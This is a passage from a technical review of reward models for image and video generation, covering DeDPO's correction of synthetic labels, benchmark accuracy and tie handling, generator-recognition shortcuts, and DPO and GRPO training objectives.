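More labels of the same kind can't remove a systematic error, but a comparison with human labels can reveal it. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, build such a comparison into the training loss. A synthetic annotator labels all N pairs, and people also label n of them, chosen at random. Let g be the probability, according to the generator's DPO scores, that the second picture in a pair is better. For a label y of 1 or 0, the usual loss is

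ℓ(g, y) = −y ln g − (1 − y) ln(1 − g).

(The published formula has the wrong sign on its second term.) If z is the human label and ẑ the synthetic one, the corrected loss is

A reward model g can be trained on labels ẑ from an existing reward model, with human labels z on some of the pairs used to correct the errors in ẑ. The training loss is L = mean of ℓ(g, ẑ) over all N pairs + mean of [ℓ(g, z) − ℓ(g, ẑ)] over the n pairs with human labels, where ℓ is the loss on one pair. The first term is the average loss against the existing model's labels. The second term estimates how much that average would change if human labels replaced them, so adding it corrects the loss for the existing model's labeling errors.

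The first mean is the loss computed with synthetic labels on every pair. The second is the average change in loss when human labels replace the synthetic ones on a sample of pairs. Because the sample is random, the synthetic labels' error on it equals, on average, their error on the whole set. The expected loss is therefore the same as if people had labelled every pair, however inaccurate the synthetic labels are.

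The same loss can be written with a single adjusted label per pair. A pair without a human label keeps ẑ, and a pair with one gets

ẑ + (N/n)(z − ẑ).

If a label of 1 means that the muted picture is better, the labeller that always favours saturated colours gives every pair a 0. People check one pair in four, so N/n is 4. Among four similar pairs where people prefer the muted picture, the three unchecked pairs keep the wrong label of 0, and the checked pair gets 0 + 4 × (1 − 0) = 4. The four labels average 1, which is the label people would have given each pair. When the labeller and the person agree, the correction is zero.

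With a label of 4, the loss on that pair has no minimum and keeps falling as g approaches 1, so a generator that memorised the checked pair could lower its loss without learning anything about saturation. The multiplier also magnifies the effect of a careless human label when it contradicts a correct synthetic one. The correction is right on average over many samples of human labels, but it can be noisy in a single training run, especially when n is a small fraction of N.

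The method assumes that the annotator was not trained on the human labels used to correct it. An annotator that had memorised those labels would match them on every checked pair, so the correction would be zero and its errors on other pairs would remain. Under further conditions, such as smooth models and bounded predictions, Pham and colleagues prove that the squared error of the trained model is at most of the order of 1/N + e⁴, where e is the annotator's error. Halving e divides the second term by 16, so a fairly accurate annotator adds little error. The bound leaves out constants, which can be large when N/n is large.

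### Three sources of synthetic labels

To test the method, Pham and colleagues took 5,000 human-labelled pairs, kept 1,250 of the labels and replaced the rest with synthetic ones. They tried three annotators. The first was the generator, which labelled pairs according to its own DPO scores, breaking the independence assumption. The second was CLIP, which agreed with people about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The third was the VLM Qwen2.5-VL, which agreed with them about 80% of the time.

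They left out reward models such as PickScore because the method is for developers who lack a large human dataset. They therefore did not test it directly on labels like those in Syn-Pic. PickScore would also be a doubtful choice for these pairs because many may come from its training data.

The table gives the average PickScore of the trained generators' pictures. On PickScore's scale, a picture that scores 0.2 higher than another should win about 55% of the time.

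| Generator and loss | Labels from the generator | Labels from CLIP | Labels from Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, plain DPO | 21.79 | 21.46 | 21.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DeDPO | 21.84 | 21.90 | 21.91 |
| SDXL, plain DPO | 22.60 | 22.50 | 22.61 |
| SDXL, DeDPO | 22.62 | 22.57 | 22.83 |

With the 1,250 human labels alone, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 21.76 and SDXL 22.57. With all 5,000 human labels, they scored 21.88 and 22.84, so DeDPO with Qwen's labels matched full human labelling on this measure.

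CLIP's labels contain almost no information about human preferences, which makes its results a useful check. For SDXL, the correction brought the score back to exactly what the human labels alone had achieved, which is the desired result. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised the score to 21.90, higher than with 5,000 human labels. CLIP's labels are unlikely to explain that, so some of DeDPO's advantage on the smaller generator probably has another cause, such as a change in how strongly each human label affects training.

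The gains also depend on the dataset. On 5,000 pairs from HPD v2, DeDPO changed the score by −0.03 to +0.07 compared with plain DPO. There was little room for improvement on that dataset, since increasing the human labels from 1,250 to 5,000 made no difference for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Adding more synthetic labels

In another experiment, Pham and colleagues kept the number of human labels at about 1,200 and added more and more pairs labelled by Qwen. The table shows the PickScore for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

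| Synthetic labels | 3,800 | 8,800 | 38,800 | 98,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 21.71 | 21.82 | 21.70 | 21.69 |
| DeDPO | 21.91 | 21.92 | 21.96 | 21.89 |

Plain DPO improved slightly at first, then declined. With 98,800 synthetic labels, it scored below the 21.76 achieved with human labels alone. A systematic error should cause this kind of decline, though the added pairs may also have been of lower quality than the carefully filtered first 5,000.

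DeDPO stayed ahead throughout, but it hardly improved either. The correction kept the extra labels from doing harm but did not make them useful. DeDPO improved just as little when the number of human labels grew from 1,250 to 25,000 in step with the synthetic ones, so a shortage of human labels does not fully explain the result.

Pham and colleagues also compared Qwen's errors with random ones. They replaced Qwen's labels with human labels, 20% of them flipped at random to give about the same error rate. Plain DPO scored 21.49 with the random flips and 21.71 with Qwen's labels, while DeDPO scored 21.72 and 21.91. The random errors did more harm at this scale, probably because Qwen errs mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm, whereas random flips also affect pairs with an obvious winner.

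When Qwen and human labellers disagreed in the cases Pham and colleagues examined, Qwen favoured pictures that kept to the style and content of the prompt. People often chose the more photorealistic picture, even when the prompt had asked for a painting. DeDPO treats the human label as the truth, so it counts each of these disagreements as Qwen's mistake. A developer who cares about following the prompt might prefer Qwen's choices in these cases.

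For the same reason, DeDPO can't remove a bias that people share with the annotator. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank sets of faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Asking human raters a different question may therefore reduce this bias, but correcting towards their existing labels can't.

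### When the labeller is also the judge

Evaluation is circular when the reward model that labelled the training data, or a closely related one, also scores the trained generator. The generator then scores higher for reproducing the reward model's errors.

Evaluating an image generator with the same reward model that labelled its training data can be misleading, as an experiment by Lee and colleagues shows. They trained SDXL with DPO on labels from VILA, a model that rates the look of a picture without considering the prompt. The trained version beat the original on 81.8% of prompts when scored by VILA, but on 52.6% when scored by MPS and only 46.4% when scored by VQAScore, so by that last measure its pictures matched their prompts less well than before. Their calibrated method reduced the loss, with 49.6% on VQAScore. When they used MPS, VQAScore and VILA together as labellers, all three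 average scores rose, but none of them was then independent of the training. The improvement on GenEval, from 0.55 to 0.59, is better evidence because GenEval relies on object detection.

Karthik and colleagues have the same problem on a smaller scale, since VQAScore is both one of their five labellers and one of their test measures. None of the other measures in their table was used as a labeller. The researchers also asked people to compare pictures for 450 prompts, and people preferred the RankDPO version of SDXL to both the original and a version trained on Pick-a-Pic.

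The evaluation of DeDPO is harder to interpret because it included no human raters. Its main measures, PickScore and HPSv2, were trained on the same two human datasets that supplied the training pairs. Pham and colleagues also used a different kind of judge, the VLM Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two kinds of evaluation disagree. SDXL trained with DeDPO has a PickScore of 22.83, almost the same as the 22.84 for the version trained on 5,000 human labels. Gemini preferred the DeDPO version in about 57% of comparisons and the other in about 30%, with the rest tied. Gemini might share some of Qwen's biases, since both are VLMs. But Gemini preferred DeDPO even more often, about 77% of the time, when the alternative was plain DPO, which used the same Qwen labels without correction.

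Which reward model looks better can depend on the judge. Ban and colleagues trained one version of a generator with their Arena reward model and another with PickScore, using the same additional rewards for both. Under their main judge, the Arena version had a win rate of 64.2% and the PickScore version 58.1%. Under an independent judge, GPT-5.4, the order reversed: the Arena version had 56.1% and the PickScore version 61.1%. Both versions improved on the starting point under both judges, so the improvement is better supported than any ranking of the two.

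Human votes can't correct a bias that came from human votes. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard between real photographs and generated faces. When the generated faces were more attractive, they led by 124 Elo points, which means winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points. An object detector wouldn't detect this bias either, because every picture contains the face that the prompt asked for. Detecting it requires a test that varies one attribute and holds everything else constant, such as the edited photographs.

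## How well simulated raters agree with people

Researchers test a reward model on pairs of outputs that people have already compared. The model scores each output, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the one people preferred higher. Random guessing gets 50%, and no model can reach 100% because people disagree with one another.

The test pairs must be held out, meaning the model did not train on them. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench were also in RLAIF-V, a training set. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V were right on 80% of those 326 pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had not trained on that data. The advantage disappeared on the other 921 pairs.

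### Two kinds of tie

People may call two clips equal, and a reward model may give two clips the same score. Researchers differ in how they handle these ties, and the choice can change which model ranks higher.

*VideoGen-RewardBench* reports accuracy both with and without the pairs that people rated as equal. To include them, its scoring program counts a pair as tied if the model's two scores differ by less than a threshold, tries every possible threshold, and reports the accuracy at the best one. VideoReward gets 73.6% without tied pairs and 61.3% with them, while random scores get 50.3% and 41.9%. The accuracy with ties is a best case because the program uses people's ratings to choose the threshold.

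Ties in a reward model's own scores matter most when the model uses few distinct values. Li and colleagues ran nine reward models on IsoVRBench, their benchmark of constructed pairs. LiFT produced only ten different scores and tied on 61% of the pairs, while VisionReward tied on 21%. VisionReward averaged 58.0% and ranked seventh when ties counted as wrong answers, but averaged 71.3% and ranked second when its ties were left out. Li, Fan and colleagues give half a point for a tie, which is what a coin toss would earn on average. By that rule, VisionReward would get about 68.5%.

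Leaving ties out of the accuracy calculation can make a poor scoring method look excellent. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B rate clips from 1 to 5. When it wrote the rating as a number, it gave the two clips different ratings in only 58 of 240 pairs, and it ranked 54 of those correctly (93%). The researchers then averaged the five possible ratings, weighting each by the probability that the VLM gave it. The ratings now differed in 239 pairs, and the VLM ranked 190 of those correctly, which lowered its accuracy to 79.5% even though it got more than three times as many pairs right.

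Asking for finer scores may not help. When Li and colleagues asked another VLM, Qwen3-VL, for scores with two decimal places, it used nine different values and still gave both items the same score in 54% of pairs.

### The benchmarks and the best scores

VideoGen-RewardBench has about 26,500 pairs of clips from 12 generators. People labelled the pairs for overall preference, visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt.

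GenAI-Bench covers images and video. The video part that Li and colleagues used has 1,270 pairs of videos with a clear winner, made with ten generators. Two works from 2024 share the name GenAI-Bench. *Omni-Reward* (2025) credits the benchmark to Jiang and colleagues, while Li and colleagues cite a paper by a different team. Scores from different papers may therefore be based on different pairs.

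MJ-Bench-Video comes from the MJ-VIDEO project, which uses 28 criteria per clip. Li and colleagues tested on only 116 of the benchmark's pairs, so each score has a standard error of more than four points.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2) has 1,000 labelled pairs for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, producing answers that mix text and images, and reasoning. It tests judges on each pair in both orders, which makes no difference to a reward model that scores each output separately.

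Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, built WorldRewardBench to test whether judges notice faulty reasoning about the world. Each clip starts from a given image and must show what happens next, for example when someone quickly pulls a tablecloth away. The benchmark has about 6,000 pairs from 11 generators. Fifteen trained annotators rated clips from 1 to 5 on reasoning, consistency over time and appearance, and the researchers combined the ratings with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The clip with the higher total wins, and totals less than 0.1 apart make a tie. The labels therefore depend on the weights as well as on the annotators. A clip rated one point higher on reasoning and one point lower on consistency leads by 0.1, which is enough to win unless the researchers' filter for narrow margins removes the pair. (The similarly named WorldReward-Bench, from *WorldReward* (2026),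 has 760 pairs and tests generators that follow camera instructions.)

For each benchmark, the table gives the highest accuracy reported by Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, or Wu, Cui and colleagues. The figures for VideoGen-RewardBench and WorldRewardBench leave out pairs that people called equal.

| Benchmark | Best accuracy | Model |
|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 77.5% | UnifiedReward-2.0-8B |
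| GenAI-Bench, images | 74.8% | UnifiedReward-Flex-32B |
| GenAI-Bench, video | 82.8% | UnifiedReward-Flex-32B |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 72.0% | UnifiedReward-Flex-8B |
| MMRB2, images from text | 69.9% | UnifiedReward-Flex-32B |
| WorldRewardBench | 74.4% | Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking |

Small differences between scores mean little when the scores come from different papers. Li and colleagues report 69.9% for VideoReward on GenAI-Bench video, while Wang and colleagues report 73.1%. On MJ-Bench-Video, Li and colleagues report the higher score, 66.4% compared with 63.4%. Increasing a model's size helps only up to a point. Increasing UnifiedReward-Flex from 2 billion to 8 billion parameters raised its accuracy by three to seven points on the four benchmarks Wang and colleagues used. Increasing it further to 32 billion added at most 1.4 points, and accuracy on MJ-Bench-Video fell slightly.

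### General-purpose judges

Wu, Cui and colleagues also used WorldRewardBench to test general-purpose VLMs from 2026, which were not specially trained as reward models. They asked each model to compare two clips in one request and, separately, to rate clips one at a time.

| Judge | Compared together, ties dropped | Compared together, ties kept | Rated separately, ties kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 74.4% | 67.1% | 57.8% |
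| Qwen3.5-27B-Thinking | 73.1% | 67.7% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.4% | 63.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 63.0% | 54.4% | 55.8% |

Comparing clips in pairs instead of rating each one separately raised accuracy by about ten points for three of the four judges. It also requires more judgments during training, since eight clips need 28 comparisons but only eight separate ratings. The open 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 received eight frames per clip and the Qwen models about ten. Every judge did worst on tasks that depend on text or data, such as reading a chart correctly.

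Simulated raters can also agree with people overall but have different priorities. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson collected human ratings of image pairs on six attributes and overall, then asked several older VLMs the same questions. GPT-4o agreed with people most on whether the requested objects were present, but this attribute was the least connected of the six with people's overall ratings. It was strongly connected with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings. A reward model trained on Claude's overall ratings could therefore favour ugly pictures that contain all the requested objects more than people would. The evidence is limited because only one person rated each pair and most of the raters were AI researchers.

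### Eleven models on IsoVRBench

IsoVRBench has 1,000 constructed pairs for each of its eight interventions, so it can show which differences between clips a reward model detects. Li and colleagues tested the nine reward models on it, along with two VLMs used as judges. In the table, "reordered frames" is Temporal Shuffle, "held frames" is Frame Hold and "smaller generator" is Weak Gen (5B). Ties count as wrong except in the second column of numbers.

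| Model | Average | Average, ties left out | Reordered frames | Held frames | Smaller generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 73.3 | 73.6 | 60.8 | 71.6 | 77.9 |
| PickScore | 69.7 | 69.7 | 45.0 | 54.2 | 89.6 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 68.4 | 69.8 | 47.7 | 49.5 | 88.2 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 68.1 | 69.5 | 52.6 | 54.3 | 86.7 |
| VideoScore v1 | 66.2 | 70.3 | 49.5 | 39.8 | 81.5 |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 54.2 | 34.9 | 82.4 |
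| VisionReward | 58.0 | 71.3 | 27.7 | 31.7 | 86.3 |
| VideoScore2 | 47.9 | 64.8 | 38.2 | 35.9 | 61.0 |
| LiFT | 19.5 | 50.7 | 11.9 | 8.9 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 70.1 | – | 58.9 | 64.7 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (judge) | 69.3 | – | 57.1 | 60.8 | 82.6 |
| People | 96.4 | – | 100 | 93 | 98 |

Most models can tell a clip made by a large generator from one made by a small generator, but few can tell an orderly clip from a scrambled one, although people did so every time. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B did no better than VideoReward, so the failure isn't specific to reward models. PickScore could hardly have done well on this test, because it averages the scores of single frames.

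VideoReward has the best average of the eleven reward models but ranks only eighth on pairs in which a weaker generator made the losing clip. A developer who tested only on those pairs would have ranked PickScore first.

### What more frames change

Most of these models sample only six to ten frames from a five-second clip, which might be too few to show the disorder. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the two tests that reuse the original's frames, giving each model between 4 and 48 frames where it could accept them.

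Several models detected stuttering better when given more frames. VideoReward rose from 57.7% with four frames to 82.3% at its best setting, while GPT-4.1 gained 18.9 points and Qwen3-VL-8B gained 16.2. With denser sampling, two neighbouring samples are more likely to be the same picture, which reveals a held frame.

Detecting the wrong order requires relating frames that are further apart, and for this error extra frames raised scores by an average of only 1.5 points across the eleven models. VideoReward improved from 49.2% to 66.1%, but GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B each dropped by more than six points.

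Training made a larger difference. A reward model with VideoReward's architecture, trained on constructed pairs that included reordered ones, reached 84.9% on new prompts while sampling two frames per second. The frames VideoReward already received therefore contained the necessary information.

### Recognising the generator

A reward model can do well on an ordinary benchmark by recognising which generator made each clip. In VideoGen-RewardBench, Kling 1.5 wins 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 wins 16.8%, so preferring any clip that looks like Kling's work is a good strategy, whatever the clip contains.

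To measure how far this strategy could go, Li and colleagues built a predictor that never receives a video. They split each benchmark into five parts. For a pair in one part, the predictor picks whichever generator beat the other more often in the remaining four parts. The table compares its accuracy with that of the reward models. The VBench-2.0 results cover 2,494 pairs from four of the benchmark's dimensions.

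| Benchmark | Generators | Names of the generators alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench, video | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

If people prefer generator A's clips to generator B's 80% of the time, a reward model that has learned only to recognise and prefer A's style will agree with them on 80% of those pairs. But it can only guess at how to rank eight clips that A made for the same prompt, because they all share that style. Tuning a generator depends on ranking clips from a single source, since the clips that compete for reward all come from the generator in training.

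Comparing the predictor with the reward models isn't entirely fair, since the predictor learns from four-fifths of the benchmark's own labels. Better generators also make better clips, so a reward model that judged every clip on its merits would often make the same choices as the predictor. An accuracy of 77% therefore doesn't show whether a reward model is judging the clips at all.

VideoReward tends to favour generators from its training data, most clearly CogVideo. In VBench-2.0, people preferred CogVideo's clips in 28.1% of its comparisons. CogVideo won 40.9% of them by VideoReward's scores, which is closer to the 44.8% it won in VideoGen-RewardBench.

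Training on constructed pairs doesn't remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained a copy of VideoReward further on such pairs, and the resulting model, IsoVRM-VR, gives CogVideo only 9.7% and Kling 81.2%, where people gave Kling 64.6%. Both figures are further from the human ones than VideoReward's, but they exaggerate the correct order of the generators, which raises accuracy. Part of IsoVRM-VR's seven-point lead over VideoReward on this benchmark therefore probably comes from ranking generators rather than clips.

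Benchmarks could expose the shortcut by reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which one generator made both clips.

### How far to trust the constructed test

The reward models scored 1,000 pairs per intervention, but people rated only 45. Even if people agreed with the label on all 45 pairs, their true agreement rate could be about 93%. That would still leave a wide gap between people and the models on reordered frames. On clips made with too few denoising steps, people agreed with the label 84% of the time and the best reward model 80.5%, but a sample of 45 pairs is too small to establish a difference.

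The reordered pairs are also unusually easy for people to judge, because Li and colleagues built them from the 1,000 clips with the most movement, all of which had much more than a typical clip.

It is less clear how much frame order matters in practice. Generators seldom scramble a clip in this way, so a reward model could fail this test and still rank real outputs well. Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy on reordered frames and accuracy on any of five published benchmarks. They conclude that the benchmarks overlook a serious weakness, but the same result would appear if the weakness rarely affected which of two real clips people prefer. The comparison also covered only nine reward models, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

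### Why accuracy may not carry over to training

Simulated raters agree with people less often when two clips are close in quality. In WorldRewardBench, a VLM judge agreed with people on 89.1% of pairs whose human scores differed by more than 1.5 points, but on only 47.5% of pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less. A benchmark's average agreement therefore depends on how many close pairs it contains. Training pairs may be mostly close ones, since clips from the same generator tend to be more similar in quality than clips from different generators.

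Accuracy also ignores the size of the difference between two scores, which many training methods use. When Tang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a written rubric, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 75.4%, but the standard deviation of its scores rose from 0.26 to 0.47. They chose the version with the rubric because nearly equal scores give a generator little to learn from. This argument is weaker for methods that rescale the scores within each group of outputs, because rescaling restores differences that were all shrunk by the same factor, though it also amplifies any noise in the scores.

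A fixed set of pairs can't show how accurate a reward model remains once a generator is trained on its scores. The generator may start to produce outputs unlike any in the benchmark, including some that the reward model scores too highly.

The reward model that agrees better with human labels does not always train the better generator. Tang and colleagues tuned a Wan2.2 generator for visual quality, separately with their own reward model, RewardVerse, and with VideoReward. VideoReward is more accurate on the visual quality labels of VideoGen-RewardBench (75.6% against 66.0%), but RewardVerse produced slightly better results on an automatic measure of image quality, which rose from 0.640 to 0.653 with RewardVerse and to 0.648 with VideoReward. A measure of fit to the prompt rose from 0.428 to 0.446 with RewardVerse and fell to 0.392 with VideoReward. Li and colleagues had a similar result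 with human raters, who preferred the generator trained on constructed-pair rewards even though VideoReward was more accurate on three of four benchmarks.

By contrast, when Wang and colleagues tuned the image generator FLUX.1-dev with each of six reward models, the tuned generators' GenEval scores followed exactly the same order as the reward models' accuracy on MMRB2, from HPSv2 (55.0% accuracy, GenEval score 58.4) to UnifiedReward-Flex (69.2% and 69.6). Accuracy may not be the whole reason, because the reward from UnifiedReward-Flex took a different form, the share of pairwise comparisons that each image won. The untuned generator scored 62.2, so training on HPSv2, PickScore or HPSv3 made it worse at following prompts, although all three predict human preferences better than chance.

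## How a generator is trained on the scores

A developer can use a reward model to choose among finished outputs, label pairs for preference training, or reinforce the denoising steps that led to a high score. If the score is differentiable, the developer can also calculate how changing each pixel would raise it and adjust the generator accordingly. Choosing among outputs optimizes for the score least strongly, and following its gradient usually does so most strongly.

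### The objective and the KL penalty

Most of these methods aim, exactly or roughly, at one objective. They look for the generator p_θ that maximises

E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref).

Here r(x, c) is the score of output x for prompt c, E is the average over the generator's outputs, and p_ref is a frozen copy of the original generator. The second term is the KL penalty. It multiplies a constant β by the KL divergence,

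KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref) = E[ln(p_θ(x) / p_ref(x))],

which is zero when the two generators behave identically and grows as the new one favours outputs that the original rarely made. Suppose 10% of the original's pictures have very saturated colours, and training raises the share to 50% without changing anything else. The divergence is then 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.51. If β is 0.1, the change pays off only if it raises the average score by more than 0.05.

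The objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues use as the starting point for their methods:

p(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x, c) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two pictures that the original generator makes equally often, with scores one point apart. At β = 1, the ideal generator makes the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, which is also the share of people the Bradley–Terry model expects to prefer it. At β = 0.1, it makes that picture about 22,000 times as often as the other. A small β therefore turns a modest majority preference into near-certainty.

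### Selection

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs and doesn't change the generator. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 outputs lies about 1.0 standard deviation above the average, the best of 16 about 1.8 and the best of 64 about 2.3, so each fourfold increase in n brings a smaller gain. Best-of-n also limits how strongly outputs can be optimized against the reward model, because it can't make any output more than n times as likely as it was before.

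Wu and colleagues tested this with VideoRM on prompts that each came with ten clips. VideoRM's choices did better on the human-labelled benchmark as the number of clips it could choose from rose from one to two, four and then eight. In the test with 32 clips per prompt, annotators preferred VideoRM's choices to PickScore's 62% of the time and to CLIP's 72% of the time. They also preferred them to HPSv2's.

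Best-of-n has to generate and score n outputs every time someone uses the generator. Filtering avoids this by training the generator on the highest-scoring outputs, with the same loss as in its original training. A softer version, reward-weighted regression, keeps every output but multiplies its training loss by exp(r), where r is the output's score. The weights can be fairly even. For four images with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, they are 0.18, 0.22, 0.27 and 0.33 after scaling to add up to 1, so the worst image gets more than half the weight of the best. Both methods train the generator only to imitate outputs, not to move away from bad ones.

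### Preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adds that push. It starts from the exact solution above, rearranged to express the score in terms of the two generators:

r(x, c) = β · ln(p(x) / p_ref(x)) + β · ln Z.

Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. What remains is a loss for the generator itself:

L = −ln σ(β · ln[p_θ(w) / p_ref(w)] − β · ln[p_θ(l) / p_ref(l)]),

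where w is the winner of a pair and l the loser.

For a diffusion model, the probability of a finished image is too expensive to calculate. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces it with the generator's error at predicting noise. As in RankDPO, let d be the generator's squared error on an image minus the frozen copy's. The loss becomes

L = −ln σ(−(β/2) · (d_w − d_l)).

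At the start both differences are zero, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 100, and training lowers the error on the winner by 0.02 and raises it on the loser by 0.01, the loss falls to 0.20. The loss depends only on the gap between the two differences, so it also falls if the generator gets worse on both images, as long as it gets worse by more on the loser. This may partly explain why Liu and colleagues found that long training with DPO badly damaged video quality, even while some measured qualities improved. They limited the damage with LoRA, which freezes the generator's weights and trains a small set of added ones.

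Flow-DPO is Liu and colleagues' version of DPO for flow models, which predict a direction v instead of the noise. The squared error in the noise equals (1 − t)² times the squared error in v, where t runs from 0 for a clean clip to 1 for pure noise. Substituting this into the loss replaces β with β(1 − t)², which at t = 0.9 is a hundredth of β. They compared this version with a simpler one that keeps β constant.

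For the comparison, VideoReward relabeled the training pairs to simulate human feedback. The first three numeric columns give the percentage of prompts on which VideoReward scored the trained generator's clip above the original's. The last column gives the trained generator's total score on VBench, a separate set of automatic tests on which the original generator scored 83.2.

| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Fit to prompt | VBench |
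|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the winners | 61.3 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 82.3 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 59.1 | 69.7 | 48.4 | 82.3 |
| Flow-DPO, β(1 − t)² | 88.4 | 91.2 | 28.1 | 80.9 |
| Flow-DPO, constant β | 91.0 | 81.0 | 68.3 | 83.4 |

Both versions of DPO raised the scores for appearance much more than imitation did. The derived version lowered the score for following the prompt, while the constant version improved all three scores. VideoReward both labelled the training data and scored the results, so its scores measure how well each method raises the reward. On VBench, the best method gained only 0.2 points over the original model, though Liu and colleagues report that human raters also preferred it.

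The paper attributes the derived version's failure to its weak influence on the generator at high noise levels. This explanation is incomplete, because the small factor that weakens its influence also shrinks the first updates at those levels. The paper also suggests that uneven weights across noise levels make training less stable, since one network handles all the levels.

Ordinary DPO uses a fixed dataset of pairs, which become less typical of the generator's output as training proceeds. Online DPO generates and labels new pairs at intervals. This usually works better but requires running the reward model throughout training.

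### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats generation as a series of decisions. In DDPO, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, the situation at each step consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image x_t. The decision is the slightly cleaner image x_{t−1}, and the reward arrives only after the last step. In a diffusion model each decision includes a random draw from a bell curve around the generator's prediction, so its probability is easy to calculate. The basic update is

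θ ← θ + η · A · Σ_t ∇ ln p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c),

where η is the size of the update and A, the advantage, says how much better the finished image scored than expected. If A is positive, the update moves each prediction towards the random draw that the generator happened to make, and if A is negative, away from it. The reward model supplies only a number, so it can be a program that counts objects or a VLM that writes a verdict.

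Flow models make no random draws after the starting noise, so this update has nothing to reinforce. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved the problem by adding noise during generation. Several of them had also worked on VideoReward. When time runs backwards by a small amount h, their generator takes the step

x_{t−h} = x_t − h · [v + (σ²/2t) · (x_t + (1 − t)v)] + σ√h · ε.

With σ = 0, this is the ordinary step along v. The expression x_t + (1 − t)v is the generator's estimate of the noise still in the image. The new step removes slightly more of that noise and adds fresh noise ε, in amounts that leave the overall distribution of images unchanged. The noise level σ, which changes with t, sets how much the generator explores. Learning was slower when σ was too low, but setting it too high ruined the images and left every reward at zero.

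Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, made the same conversion in the same month and applied it to video as well as images. They had found that DDPO was unstable and always diverged on flow models.

### Advantages within a group

Both projects calculate the advantage with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training. The generator makes a group of outputs for one prompt, and output i gets the advantage

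A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If four images generated for the same prompt have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the denoising steps that produced the last two images more likely and those that produced the first two less likely. Comparing images within a group suits Bradley–Terry scores because they have no common zero across prompts. According to Xue and colleagues, DDPO calculates advantages across all prompts together. Images for an easy prompt could then receive high advantages only because the prompt is easy.

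Now suppose the four rewards are 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503. The mean is 0.5015 and the standard deviation is 0.0011, so the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update is as strong as before, even though people might see no difference between these images and the order may come only from noise in the reward model.

Random noise of this kind wastes computation but tends to average out over many groups, whereas a small consistent preference does not. If the reward model adds 0.001 for slightly stronger colours and the images are otherwise equal, the most colourful image gets an advantage of 1.34 in every such group. The problem may grow during training because the images in a group become more alike. In Xue and colleagues' examples, different random seeds give similar pictures after training.

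Pref-GRPO, a variant from 2025, replaces each image's score with the share of pairwise comparisons it wins within its group. Wang and colleagues used a reward of this form to train FLUX.1-dev with UnifiedReward-Flex. For four images in a clear order, the shares are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and normalising them gives the same four advantages again. Pairwise comparison therefore doesn't weaken the signal when the images are nearly equal. It helps only if comparing close images directly ranks them more reliably than scoring them separately. On WorldRewardBench, comparing clips directly made three of four judges about ten points more accurate, though that figure covers both easy and close pairs. A judge that can declare a tie would help more, since four tied images have equal shares and none should gain an advantage. Pairwise comparison would also require 276 judgements for a group of 24 images.

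Normalising the rewards within a group makes the generator learn more from a success when successes are rare. Xue and colleagues tried a pass-or-fail reward, giving 1 to images whose HPSv2.1 score exceeded 0.28 and 0 to the rest. They generate 12 images per prompt. If only one passes, it gets an advantage of 3.3 and each failure gets −0.3. If half pass, each success gets 1 and each failure gets −1.

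### The full objective

Each batch of images is expensive, so developers often make several updates with it. By the later updates, the generator no longer matches the version that made the images. GRPO tracks the difference with the ratio

ρ = p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c),

where p_old is the version that made them. In Flow-GRPO, training maximises the average, over all images and steps, of

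min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref).

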